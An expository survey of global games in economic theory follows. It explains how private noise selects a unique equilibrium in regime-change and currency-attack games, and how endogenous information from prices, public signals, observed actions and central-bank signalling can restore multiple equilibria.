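# Endogenous Information and Equilibrium Selection in Global Games

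## Global games with fixed information and the single outcome they select

A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees the state of the world with a little private noise. In a coordination game, an action is worthwhile only if enough other people take it, such as selling a currency short, withdrawing money from a shaky bank, or joining a revolt. Game theorists predict play with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Coordination games often have several Nash equilibria, and the concept gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Equilibrium selection is the search for such a reason.

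Global games offer a way to select one outcome when a game has several. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showing that with two players and two actions, a small amount of noise in the players' information can leave a single outcome where the noiseless game has two. Economists have since applied it to currency crises, bank runs, debt and political upheaval, and *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) ranks the framework among the cornerstones of modern economic theory. The classic results, which serve as the benchmark, take the players' information as fixed, meaning that signals come from outside the model and nothing anyone does alters them. Very often, though, people produce, buy or release the information themselves. Economists call such information endogenous, and with it the game may no longer have a single outcome.

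### The regime-change game

Many small players, with a total mass of one, each decide whether to attack a status quo, such as a currency peg, a bank or a government. The strength of the status quo is a number θ, called the fundamental. The status quo falls only if the share of players who attack, A, exceeds θ. Attacking costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and attackers receive 1 if the status quo falls, so a successful attack earns 1 − c and a failed one loses c. Players who stay out receive 0. Angeletos and Werning use this form of the game in *Crises and Prices* (2006), and it goes back to Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin.

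Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If θ is below 0, the status quo falls even when nobody attacks, so attacking is best whatever the others do. If θ is above 1, the status quo survives even when everybody attacks, so staying out is best. These two ranges of θ are the dominance regions. In the critical region between them, the outcome depends on how many attack.

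When θ = 0.7 and c = 0.4, the game has two equilibria. If all the others attack, A is 1, the status quo falls, and each attacker earns 0.6, so nobody wants to stay out. If none of the others attacks, a single small player cannot bring down the status quo and would lose 0.4 by trying, so nobody wants to attack. The same reasoning works for every θ between 0 and 1. There is no equilibrium in which only some players attack, because players who know θ and foresee A also know whether the attack will succeed, so they all prefer the same action.

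In their survey *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) trace this indeterminacy to two simplifying assumptions that modellers adopted for convenience. The first is that the fundamentals are common knowledge, and the second is that each player is certain in equilibrium what the others will do. Together, these assumptions let players coordinate their beliefs and actions perfectly on either outcome.

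### Deleting dominated strategies

Players now cannot observe θ exactly. Player i receives a private signal x = θ + σξ, where ξ is a standard normal error, independent across players, and σ is the size of the noise. Before the signals arrive, every value of θ on the real line is equally likely. This prior has infinite total mass, but that causes no problem because only the beliefs formed after the signal matter. A player who receives x believes that θ is normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation σ.

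One can solve the game by eliminating dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and then repeating this with the strategies that remain. Let c = 0.4 and σ = 0.1. The most discouraging assumption a player could make is that nobody else will attack. The status quo then falls only if θ is below 0. A player with signal x believes this has probability Φ(−x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and should attack if that probability exceeds 0.4, which it does for any signal below 0.025. Players with such signals attack regardless of what they expect of the others.

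Every player can work out that all players with signals below 0.025 will attack. A is then larger than θ for every θ up to about 0.14, so the status quo falls for all such θ even if no one with a higher signal attacks. Attacking is therefore the only sensible choice for signals up to about 0.16, which raises the bound on θ again.

The same reasoning applies to players with high signals. Even if everybody else attacks, the status quo falls only for θ below 1. A player with a signal above 1.025 thinks its fall is less than 40 percent likely and stays out. Without those players, no attack can succeed when θ is above about 0.90, so players with somewhat lower signals stay out too.

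| Round of deletion | Status quo certain to fall below | Status quo certain to survive above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The bounds converge to 0.6 from both sides, leaving only one strategy. With less noise, each step is shorter and the process takes more rounds, but it reaches the same limit. The process needs a dominance region at each end to start. If a unanimous attack succeeded at every θ, for instance, "always attack" would survive as an equilibrium. A player with a signal of 0.5 and tiny noise knows that θ is in neither dominance region, but the existence of those regions still determines what the player does. Van Damme and Carlsson call this a remote influence.

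### The threshold 1 − c

A shorter way to reach the answer is to look for an equilibrium directly. The usual concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs. Each player's action must be best given the player's beliefs at the time, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. This adds little to a Nash equilibrium with uncertainty when all players move at once, but it matters when some move first and others draw conclusions from their moves.

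Suppose players attack when their signal is below some cutoff x*. At strength θ, the share with signals that low is A = Φ((x* − θ)/σ), which shrinks as θ rises. There is therefore a regime threshold θ*, below which the status quo falls, at the point where the size of the attack just equals the strength:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

A player whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent between attacking and staying out, so the probability of success has to equal the cost:

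Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the two left-hand sides add up to 1. Hence θ* + c = 1, or

θ* = 1 − c

With c = 0.4, the threshold value of θ at which the status quo gives way is 0.6 for every σ. The cutoff signal, x* = θ* + σΦ⁻¹(θ*), does change with the noise, from about 0.63 when σ is 0.1 to about 0.85 when σ is 1.

The noise drops out of the threshold because the player at the cutoff considers every size of attack equally likely. Everyone with a lower signal attacks, so the size of the attack is that player's rank in the population, counted from the lowest signal. With a flat prior, players cannot infer their rank from their signal, so a signal of 0.63 might be among the lowest or among the highest. The attack is smaller than some share a when θ lies above x* − σΦ⁻¹(a), and for a player whose signal is x* the probability of that is exactly a. The attack succeeds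 if its size exceeds θ*, which has probability 1 − θ*. Setting this probability equal to c gives θ* = 1 − c.

Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally probable. They turn them into a rule of thumb in which a player estimates θ from the signal, supposes that every attack size is equally likely, and chooses the best action given those beliefs. In some games this reproduces equilibrium play exactly. In the regime-change game it does so exactly only in the limit as the noise vanishes, because the cutoff signal is 1 − c under the rule and 1 − c + σΦ⁻¹(1 − c) in equilibrium. Players away from the cutoff do not hold uniform beliefs; for example, a player with a very low signal expects nearly everyone to attack.

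The selected outcome is not necessarily the one the players would prefer. At θ = 0.8, each player would earn 0.6 if everyone attacked, but with small noise hardly anyone does.

### Two players and risk dominance

In the two-player games that van Damme and Carlsson studied, the noise selects the equilibrium that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had called risk dominant, which is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating. In Rousseau's stag hunt, for example, each of two hunters can chase hares, which yields h for certain, or hunt stag, which yields 1 if the other does too and 0 if not. For h between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare. A hunter loses 1 − h by leaving the stag equilibrium and h by leaving the hare equilibrium, so hare is risk dominant when h² exceeds (1 − h)², that is, when h is above one half. Equivalently,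 in a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Subtracting h from every payoff turns the game into an attack by two players, with h as the cost c.

Both hunters do better at the stag equilibrium, so many game theorists would call it the natural choice. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, respond with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. They suspect that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand.

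With more than two players, the selected outcome can differ from the risk-dominant one. In the same paper, each of n hunters sees the value of a hare with a small error. By the argument about rank, a hunter at the cutoff thinks that any number of the others, from 0 to n − 1, is equally likely to join. If the hunt needs all n, this hunter puts the chance of success at 1/n, so hunters join only when a hare is worth less than 1/n. For ten hunters the cutoff is 0.1, while Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, which assumes that players expect the others to choose independently, gives about 0.18.

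Van Damme and Carlsson also point out a more important weakness, which is that selection depends on the kind of uncertainty one adds. If each hunter may come across a hare by independent luck, instead of misjudging how many hares are in the forest, the stag hunt remains an equilibrium whenever the chance that nobody else is tempted away is high enough to make the effort worthwhile. Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that independent payoff shocks of this kind generally preserve all the equilibria of the original game. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right perturbation depends on the particular context. So the uniqueness result applies when people observe a common state imperfectly, and adding noise is not by itself enough to produce it.

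Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, later extended the result to a broader class of error distributions and showed that it holds even if players can condition their actions on a sunspot, a random event that doesn't affect payoffs. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that a single strategy profile survives as the noise vanishes for any number of players and actions, provided that higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to others. In these larger games, the profile that survives may depend on the shape of the noise.

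### Currency attacks

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) made the method popular by applying it to currency crises. A government pegs its currency above the rate at which it would float. Speculators can sell the currency short at a transaction cost t, and the government abandons the peg if the share who sell reaches a critical level a(θ), which rises with the strength of the economy, θ. When θ is common knowledge, there are three ranges of fundamentals. If fundamentals are very weak, the government abandons the peg even without an attack. If they are very strong, nobody sells because the currency would fall too little to cover the transaction cost. In the middle range, the currency is "ripe for attack", and the peg can either survive or collapse in equilibrium. Morris and Shin observed that European currencies and the Mexican peso had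 been in this range for a year or more before the crises of the early 1990s, and that models with several equilibria could not explain why the attacks came when they did.

Morris and Shin explain in terms of common knowledge how private noise removes the ambiguity. If each signal lies within ε of the true θ, a speculator knows that θ is above some level L only if their signal is above L + ε. They know that everyone knows this only if their signal is above L + 3ε, since another speculator's signal may be 2ε lower. Each further layer of "everyone knows" raises the required signal by another 2ε, so any given signal supports only a finite number of layers. It is therefore never common knowledge that the peg is out of the unstable range, even when every speculator is sure of it. Each round of deletion corresponds to one of these layers.

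The paper contained a slip. Its formula for the threshold as noise vanishes assumed that the marginal speculator gives equal odds to success and failure. In fact that speculator regards every attack size as equally likely, so an attack succeeds with probability 1 − a(θ*). The condition that Morris and Shin print in their later survey, crediting Frank Heinemann with the correction, is

(1 − a(θ*)) × (fall in the exchange rate at θ*) = t

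With a(θ) = θ and the fall equal to 1, this is again θ* = 1 − t. Under the corrected condition, more wealth among speculators raises the threshold even in the limit, because it lowers the share a(θ) needed to break the peg. This overturns the 1998 paper's policy conclusion that speculators' wealth hardly matters when their information is precise. The finding that higher transaction costs deter attacks still holds. Koeppl (2014), in *Public vs. Private Information*, works through a version with uniform errors and a fixed devaluation, where the threshold is also the same at every level of noise.

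### Adding a public signal

Morris and Shin concluded from their model that if doubts about what others believe drive attacks, a prominent announcement might restore common knowledge that the fundamentals are sound. They attributed the effect of the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico more to how public it was than to its size. But a public signal can also have the opposite effect by bringing back the second equilibrium.

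Let all players see z = θ + σ_z ε, where ε is one standard normal error common to everyone, and write σ_x for the noise in the private signals. The precision of a signal is one over its noise squared. A player's estimate of θ is now an average of x and z, weighted by their precisions. The condition on the size of the attack does not change, but the indifference condition uses the new estimate. Combining the two, as Angeletos and Werning do, gives one equation for the threshold:

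Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (σ_x/σ_z²) θ* = √(1 + σ_x²/σ_z²) Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − (σ_x/σ_z²) z

The right-hand side is a constant once z is known. On the left, Φ⁻¹ rises with a slope of at least √(2π), about 2.51, and is flattest at θ* = 1/2. The public signal subtracts a straight line of slope σ_x/σ_z². If the line is no steeper than √(2π), the left-hand side always rises and meets the constant once. If it is steeper, the left-hand side dips in the middle, and for some values of z there are three solutions. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every z if and only if

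σ_x ≤ σ_z² √(2π)

With σ_z = 0.5, the limit on private noise is about 0.63. Halving the public noise to 0.25 cuts the limit to a quarter of its value, about 0.16. Uniqueness fails, for example, when σ_z = 0.5, c = 0.4, σ_x = 1 and the public signal is 0.64. In that case θ* may be 0.03, 0.50 or 0.97, so the same players with the same information may bring down almost any status quo in the critical region or almost none.

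This analysis covers only equilibria in which players attack below a cutoff. The restriction is harmless when information is fixed, because if there is only one such equilibrium, it is the only equilibrium of any kind.

Public information has this power because all players see it, which helps them predict one another. A player relying only on a private signal cannot tell how it ranks among the others' signals. Suppose z is low and the cutoff x* is well above it. A player at the cutoff infers that the truth is probably somewhere between the two, so most others have seen lower signals and will attack. Attacking then looks safer than under uniform beliefs, so the cutoff rises and the inference grows stronger. If the public signal is precise enough, this feedback can sustain a high threshold. If the cutoff starts below z, the same feedback can push it down and sustain a low threshold. When private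 signals are much more precise than the public signal, players give z little weight and the feedback dies out. As σ_x goes to 0 with σ_z fixed, the threshold returns to 1 − c regardless of z.

The result therefore depends on which noise disappears faster. Hellwig, in *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium*, objected to the 1998 paper on this ground, arguing that if one treats common knowledge as the limit of ever better information, several equilibria remain as long as some of that information is public and valuable. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, shows that all the equilibria of the common-knowledge game return if the variance of the public signal goes to 0 more than half as fast as the variance of the private ones, which is the same comparison of σ_z² with σ_x.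 If σ_x and σ_z are equal and shrink together, uniqueness fails once they drop below about 0.4.

Uniqueness alone does not guarantee the threshold 1 − c either. In the lecture notes *Global Games*, Yildiz analyzes a similar joint investment game in which both kinds of noise shrink at rates that just preserve a single equilibrium. The cutoff can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the mean of the players' shared prior, which acts as a public signal.

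Writers on politics now use the contrast between private and public signals to think about media. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that personalized feeds replace the public signals citizens once shared, which makes coordinated revolt harder even without a censor. This argument depends on the feeds leaving people without a common signal, a claim about media that cannot be derived from the game.

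### Where the signals come from

The analysis so far takes σ_x and σ_z as given. Angeletos and Werning object that in most situations of interest information is largely endogenous, and Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, observe that games with such information often have several equilibria again. Traders get signals from market prices, from the measures a central bank takes to defend its currency, and from a regime's survival of earlier attacks. Investors pay for more precise signals, or choose which states their signals will distinguish. Regulators publish stress tests of banks, and a designer with a stake in the outcome may send each player a private message.

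## Traders who learn from a market price before they attack

Critics noticed early that the regime-change game has no markets. Atkeson (2001), in a comment on Morris and Shin's *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, described a crowd deciding whether to riot against police of unknown strength. Suppose people can trade an asset whose payout depends on the resulting insurance claims, which are large if the crowd overwhelms the police and small otherwise. If the market prices this asset accurately, the price has one value when the crowd is going to win and another when it is going to lose. Everyone can then infer the outcome from the price, so nobody has a reason to act on a private signal, and the differences in belief that produced a single equilibrium disappear. If the price does not reveal the outcome, the modeller has to explain why.

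Atkeson doubted that the method carried over to the economic examples Morris and Shin had in mind. He granted that rioters are unlikely to check asset prices, but pointed out that currency traders watch forward exchange rates and options, and that depositors can look up their bank's share price. In the discussion, Morris agreed that prices would gradually reveal information in a dynamic model.

Angeletos and Werning addressed the problem by adding a financial market to the regime-change game. The market price is noisy, so it never reveals θ exactly, and the model does not restore common knowledge by assumption. The game still has several equilibria when private information is precise, even though the fixed-information game has only one in that case.

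### Asset demand and the noise in the price

The game now has two stages. Traders receive their private signals x and trade an asset. They then see the price and decide whether to attack, with the same payoffs as before. Profits in the market don't affect payoffs from the attack, so the stages are linked only by what traders learn from the price.

The asset pays a dividend equal to θ. A trader who buys k units at price p gains k(θ − p) and has utility −e^(−γw), where w is final wealth and γ measures risk aversion. With this utility and normally distributed beliefs, the best position is the expected profit per unit divided by γ times its variance:

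k = (E[θ | x, p] − p) / (γ Var[θ | x, p])

The supply of the asset is σ_ε ε, where ε is a standard normal shock that nobody observes. A low price may therefore mean that θ is low or that supply is large.

To find the price, guess that it has the form p = θ − σ_p ε for some σ_p, which makes it a public signal with noise σ_p. Traders weight x and p by their precisions, as they did x and z, and the variance of their estimate is one over the sum of the two precisions. The expected profit is x − p times the weight on x. Dividing by the variance cancels the sum of the precisions and leaves

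k = (x − p) / (γσ_x²)

The precision of the price cancels out because it has two exactly offsetting effects. A more informative price makes traders rely less on their own signals, but it also makes them more confident and so willing to hold larger positions.

Individual errors cancel across the population, so total demand is (θ − p)/(γσ_x²). Setting it equal to supply gives

p = θ − γσ_εσ_x² ε

which confirms the guess, with

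σ_p = γσ_εσ_x²

Public information therefore improves when private information does, because traders with more precise signals bet more heavily on them. If σ_x halves, a trader takes a position four times as large for the same gap between signal and price, so a given supply shock moves the price only a quarter as much. The price is also less noisy when traders are less risk-averse, because they bet more, and when supply varies less.

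### Why better private information brings several equilibria back

The second stage is the game with a public signal from the previous section, with p in place of z. Its equilibrium is unique if and only if σ_x is at most σ_p²√(2π). Substituting for σ_p, there are several equilibria whenever

σ_ε²σ_x³ < 1/(γ²√(2π))

With γ = σ_ε = 1, this means σ_x is below about 0.74. When σ_x is 1, the price noise is 1 and the equilibrium is unique. When σ_x is 0.5, the price noise falls to 0.25 and there are several equilibria. For c = 0.4, any price between about 0.33 and 0.82 can then go with three different regime thresholds. At a price of 0.57, the thresholds are 0.00003, 0.50 and 0.99997. Traders who see this price may therefore bring down almost every status quo in the critical region or almost none.

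Uniqueness depends on the ratio σ_x/σ_p², which measures how heavily public information weighs in the coordination problem. Halving the private noise σ_x halves this ratio if public noise is fixed, but multiplies it by eight if the public signal is the price. This is because more precise private information makes the price more precise by an even larger factor, and traders can use the price to predict one another.

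In the limit as either σ_x or σ_ε goes to 0 with the other fixed, there is one equilibrium in which the status quo survives at every θ between 0 and 1, and another in which it falls at every such θ. These are the outcomes of the game in which everyone knows θ. With a fixed public signal, however, the threshold would approach 1 − c as σ_x went to 0. If traders use a sunspot to choose between the two equilibria, the sunspot alone can determine whether the status quo survives at any θ between 0 and 1.

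Angeletos and Werning consider only cutoff strategies and prices that are linear in θ and ε. Their finding that several equilibria exist does not depend on this restriction, since a wider search could only add more equilibria. However, the uniqueness they report for noisier information holds only within this class.

The argument also works without a market. In the simplest example, a "talk show" broadcasts the signals of N randomly chosen people to everyone. The average of these signals has noise σ_x/√N, so several equilibria exist whenever σ_x is below N/√(2π), or about 0.4 times N. With ten guests, several equilibria exist even when σ_x = 3.

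The limit result requires public noise to fall faster than the square root of σ_x, which does not happen in some markets. Suppose the dividend is θ + η, where η is a further normal shock with standard deviation σ_η, unrelated to the regime's strength. Even a trader who knows θ exactly then faces risk in holding the asset, and so limits the position. As a result, the noise in the price cannot fall below γσ_εσ_η², and there is again a single equilibrium once σ_x is small enough. With γ = σ_ε = 1 and σ_η = 0.2, for example, there are several equilibria for σ_x between about 0.004 and 0.63 and only one outside that range. Better private information still brings back several equilibria over most of the range, but the limit result holds only if the asset tracks θ closely.

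### More volatility with a single equilibrium

Even when the equilibrium is unique, the regime's fate depends on the supply shock. A large supply lowers the price, traders take the low price as a sign of weakness, and more of them attack. Inserting p = θ − σ_p ε into the threshold equation shows that the status quo falls when θ is below

θ̂(ε) = Φ( √(1 + σ_x²/σ_p²) Φ⁻¹(1 − c) + (σ_x/σ_p) ε )

The coefficient on the shock is σ_x/σ_p = 1/(γσ_εσ_x), so it rises as either kind of noise falls. The table gives the threshold at three levels of private noise, with γ = σ_ε = 1 and c = 0.4. The equilibrium is unique at all three levels.

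| Private noise σ_x | Price noise σ_p | Threshold when supply is one standard deviation low | Threshold when supply is one standard deviation high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Better information makes the price steadier but the regime's fate harder to predict from its fundamentals. At σ_x = 0.8, a supply shock unrelated to the regime's strength can determine the outcome over most of the critical region. Multiple equilibria are thus the extreme case of a sensitivity to such shocks that already exists when the equilibrium is unique.

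### When the dividend depends on the attack

Crises usually affect the assets that people trade during them. Angeletos and Werning capture this with a dividend f = −Φ⁻¹(A), which falls as more traders attack. They chose this formula to keep everything normally distributed. If traders attack when their private signals are below a cutoff x*, the dividend equals (θ − x*)/σ_x, so it responds more strongly to θ when those signals are more precise.

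The price now conveys a signal of θ with noise σ_p = γσ_εσ_x, and there are several equilibria when

σ_ε²σ_x < 1/(γ²√(2π))

With γ = σ_ε = 1, this requires σ_x below about 0.40. In this version, each price determines a single cutoff and a single regime threshold, but several prices may clear the market. A higher price suggests a stronger regime, which discourages attacks and so raises the dividend. If this feedback is strong enough, traders demand more of the asset as the price rises over some range, and the demand curve can then cross supply three times.

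When γ = σ_ε = 1, σ_x = 0.25, c = 0.4, θ = 0.59 and the supply shock is zero, the market clears at a price of about −3.4, where nearly everyone attacks and the regime falls. The price can be negative because the dividend can be. The market also clears at 0.35, where 36 percent attack, and at 4.1, where almost nobody does, and the regime survives in both cases. As noise vanishes, the gap between the highest and lowest prices grows without limit.

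Adding an independent shock to this dividend does not restore uniqueness in the limit, because the dividend's growing response to θ outweighs the extra risk. When the equilibrium is unique, the regime's sensitivity to the supply shock is 1/(γσ_ε), so better private signals do not affect it. Less variable supply increases this sensitivity, and Angeletos and Werning found numerically that it can even make the price more volatile. They also report that Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski, and separately Emre Ozdenoren and Kathy Yuan, obtained multiple equilibrium prices in models where trading is the coordination game.

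### Interest rates and the defence of a peg

The interest rate is the most closely watched price in a currency crisis. Besides giving traders information, it is a cost to speculators who borrow the currency to sell it and a burden on the economy whose central bank must decide whether to devalue.

Tarashev (2003), in *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates*, built a model with these features in response to Atkeson's criticism and found that a single equilibrium can survive. The central bank lets the interest rate move freely. It devalues if w times the gap between domestic and foreign rates, plus the net outflow of reserves, exceeds a level that rises with θ. The gap is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the outflow between −1 and 1. The interest rate gives traders a public signal of θ with noise σ_xσ_u, where σ_u is the standard deviation of the shock behind the supply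 of domestic bonds. This noise shrinks in proportion to σ_x, which in Angeletos and Werning's model would guarantee several equilibria for precise enough signals. In Tarashev's model, when private signals are very precise, the equilibrium is unique if and only if w is below 2 and

σ_u² ≥ w²/(4 − w²)

For w = 1 the variance of the shock must be at least one third, and for w = 1.9 at least 9.3.

The difference comes from the reserves. A higher interest rate strains the economy and makes devaluation more likely, but it also attracts money into the currency, bringing in reserves that relieve the pressure. Traders see the interest rate but not the reserve flow. More precise signals help traders agree about θ, but they also bring traders' beliefs closer together. A small change in the interest rate then moves many traders at once, which makes the reserve flow harder to predict. These effects cancel,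 so σ_x does not appear in the condition. Tarashev concludes that a central bank that trades to offset supply shocks makes the interest rate more informative, which can help a sound currency, but that too much of this trading exposes the peg to sunspots.

Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005), in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, asked how the number of equilibria depends on whether the cost of high interest rates or the loss of foreign reserves triggers a devaluation. They found multiple equilibria under either trigger, provided that shocks to the bond supply are small enough and the supply of domestic assets responds strongly enough to the interest rate. The published version (Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig, 2006) concludes that noisy private signals do not change this result except in special cases, and that the uniqueness results of global games do not apply to market-based models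 of currency crises.

That conclusion seems too sweeping given Tarashev's result, though the two models conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, small supply shocks favour several equilibria. Tarashev's single equilibrium requires large shocks, and his bond supply does not respond to the interest rate at all. Whether a currency market has one equilibrium or several therefore depends on how noisy and how elastic its bond supply is, which theory alone cannot determine.

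### Watching the other players

Depositors in a bank run may learn more from the queue outside the bank than from a price. Angeletos and Werning replace the market with a public signal of the attack's size A, y = Φ⁻¹(A) + σ_ε ε. If players attack when their private signals are below a cutoff x*, then Φ⁻¹(A) = (x* − θ)/σ_x, so y is equivalent to a public signal of θ whose noise has standard deviation σ_xσ_ε. There are multiple equilibria when σ_ε²σ_x is below 1/√(2π), the same condition as for the endogenous dividend with γ = 1.

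Players in a simultaneous game ordinarily can't see what the others are doing before moving. Angeletos and Werning treat the signal as shorthand for players revising their actions as they watch one another. They also analyze a sequential version, in which an early group acts on private signals alone and later players see a noisy public signal of what that group did. This version gives similar results and approaches the simultaneous one as the early group's size approaches zero.

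If each player instead gets a private glimpse of the attack, one might expect a single equilibrium, since private signals of θ produce one. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, show that this is wrong. Let each player see A − θ, the margin by which the attack succeeds or fails, with a private normal error of standard deviation σ. Players attack when this signal is above a cutoff z*, so the size of the attack must satisfy

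A = 1 − Φ((z* − A + θ)/σ)

A appears on both sides of the equation because a larger attack raises everyone's signal and draws in more attackers. The right-hand side rises with A at a rate of up to 1/(σ√(2π)). If σ is below about 0.40, this rate exceeds 1 at some values of A, and three different attack sizes can solve the equation at the same θ.

In a simpler case in the same paper, each player sees A with an error always smaller than one half. Suppose everybody attacks when θ is below some t between 0 and 1, and nobody attacks otherwise. Every signal is then above one half during an attack and below one half otherwise, so players know for certain whether the others are attacking and want to do the same. Any t between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium, so there is a continuum of equilibria.

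Making private signals of θ more precise has no such effect because it doesn't improve a player's knowledge of the size of the attack, A. In the basic game, (x* − x)/σ_x equals Φ⁻¹(A) minus the player's own standard normal error, so the signal x is an equally noisy measure of A however small σ_x becomes. This is because players who measure θ more precisely also respond to smaller differences in it.

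Grafenhofer and Kuhle interpret their equilibria as queues that form before the bank opens, when nobody in the queue wants to leave and nobody outside wants to join. This interpretation requires that people can join and leave freely. If late movers see only early movers' irrevocable actions, a private signal of those actions is just another private signal of θ, and the usual uniqueness result applies. An earlier version, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2019), *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, adds that banks traditionally have large lobbies, which hide queues from the street.

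Seeing other people's information, even imperfectly, can have the same effect. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, two generals exchange messages and confirmations about whether conditions favour a joint attack, and each message has a small chance of getting lost. If a general who has received no messages stays put, neither attacks, however many messages arrive. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2018), each general also sees, with a small chance of error, how many messages the other has received. If that chance is small enough, there are equilibria in which they attack after one exchange, two, or any other number. In some of these, one general relies mainly on his own count, while the other relies mainly on what he sees of that count. This makes them easier for each other to predict, and they do better than when both weigh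 their signals in the same way.

Observation can also narrow the set of outcomes. In Kuhle (2026), *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, two stag hunters choose their equipment, get a noisy look at each other's, and can call off the hunt and start again after some delay. Suppose a hunter's partner normally prepares for hare but prepares for stag by mistake one time in a hundred. The hunter can always prepare for stag and go ahead only when the partner appears to have done the same. With near-perfect scouting and a delay that reduces the payoff by a thousandth, this plan is worth about 91 percent of a successful stag hunt, which beats hunting hare unless hares are worth nearly as much. As scouting becomes precise and the loss from delay becomes small, the hare equilibrium disappears, even where it is risk dominant, and the hunters almost always end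 up with the stag. The result depends on each hunter's power to veto the hunt. If either can force it to go ahead without a penalty, all the equilibria of the original stag hunt return.

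## A central bank whose defence of the currency reveals its strength

A market price gives traders information as a by-product of their own trading. A central bank that raises interest rates to protect its currency also gives them information, but it knows they will interpret the move. Speculators may read a rise as proof that the bank can hold out or as a sign that it is frightened. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, showed that the bank's signalling is enough to restore multiple equilibria, however precise the speculators' private information is.

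In the model, a policy maker learns θ and then sets the cost of attacking, r, which replaces c in the basic game. Her own cost of setting r is C(r), which is zero at the lowest level, r_min, and rises with r. Each speculator sees r and a private signal x = θ + σξ, where the error ξ has cumulative distribution function Ψ. Speculators then decide simultaneously whether to attack. Before subtracting C(r), the policy maker's payoff is θ − A if the status quo survives and 0 if it falls, so even a failed attack makes her worse off.

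If the policy maker had to fix r before learning θ, this would be the basic game, with the single threshold 1 − r. A higher r would protect the currency at more values of θ. But a policy maker who knows θ won't choose the same r at every θ, so speculators can learn something about her strength from her choice.

### An equilibrium in which nobody intervenes

Suppose speculators ignore r and attack whenever their signal is below the cutoff of the basic game with cost r_min. The policy maker then gains nothing by raising r, so she leaves it at r_min for every θ. Her choice therefore carries no information about θ, and the speculators can do no better than use that cutoff. As in the basic game, the status quo falls when θ is below 1 − r_min, which is 0.6 when r_min = 0.4.

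### Equilibria in which she intervenes

Suppose speculators stop attacking once r reaches some level r*, and ignore any smaller rise. The policy maker has two sensible choices. Raising r to r* gives her θ − C(r*). Leaving it at r_min gives her θ − A if she survives the attack and 0 if she doesn't. Raising it is worthwhile when C(r*) is smaller than both θ and the attack she would otherwise face.

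The first requirement sets the lower end of the range in which she intervenes:

θ* = C(r*)

The second sets the upper end, θ**. If speculators who see r_min attack when their signals are below x*, the attack shrinks as θ rises, and at θ** it is just as large as the cost of preventing it:

Ψ((x* − θ**)/σ) = θ*

Speculators who see r_min know that θ is either below θ*, in which case the status quo will fall, or above θ**, in which case it will survive. A speculator whose signal is exactly x* must put probability r_min on the first case. With a flat prior, the weights on the two cases are 1 − Ψ((x* − θ*)/σ) and Ψ((x* − θ**)/σ), and the second of these equals θ*. The first must then satisfy

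1 − Ψ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ* r_min/(1 − r_min)

Each of the last two equations gives an expression for x*, and setting them equal yields

θ** = θ* + σ[Ψ⁻¹(1 − θ* r_min/(1 − r_min)) − Ψ⁻¹(θ*)]

This is at least θ* as long as C(r*) ≤ 1 − r_min, so there is a separate equilibrium for every r* above r_min that satisfies this condition. Nobody attacks at r*, so nobody pays it, and its level matters only through its cost to the policy maker. Angeletos and colleagues note that she could burn money instead, to the same effect.

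When r_min = 0.4, C(r*) = 0.3 and the noise is normal with σ = 0.1, θ* is 0.30, θ** is about 0.44, and x* is about 0.38. The table shows what four policy makers of different strength can expect.

| Strength θ | Share who attack if she does nothing | Payoff from doing nothing | Payoff from raising r to r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
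| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The policy maker intervenes only if her strength is between 0.30 and 0.44. A weaker one values the currency at less than the cost of saving it, and a stronger one faces an attack too small to be worth preventing. Up to a strength of about 0.41, intervention saves a currency that would otherwise fall. From there to 0.44, it only prevents an attack she would have survived.

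At θ = 0.5, the policy maker does not change r in either this equilibrium or the one without intervention. But 12 percent attack in this equilibrium and the currency survives, while about 90 percent attack in the other and it falls.

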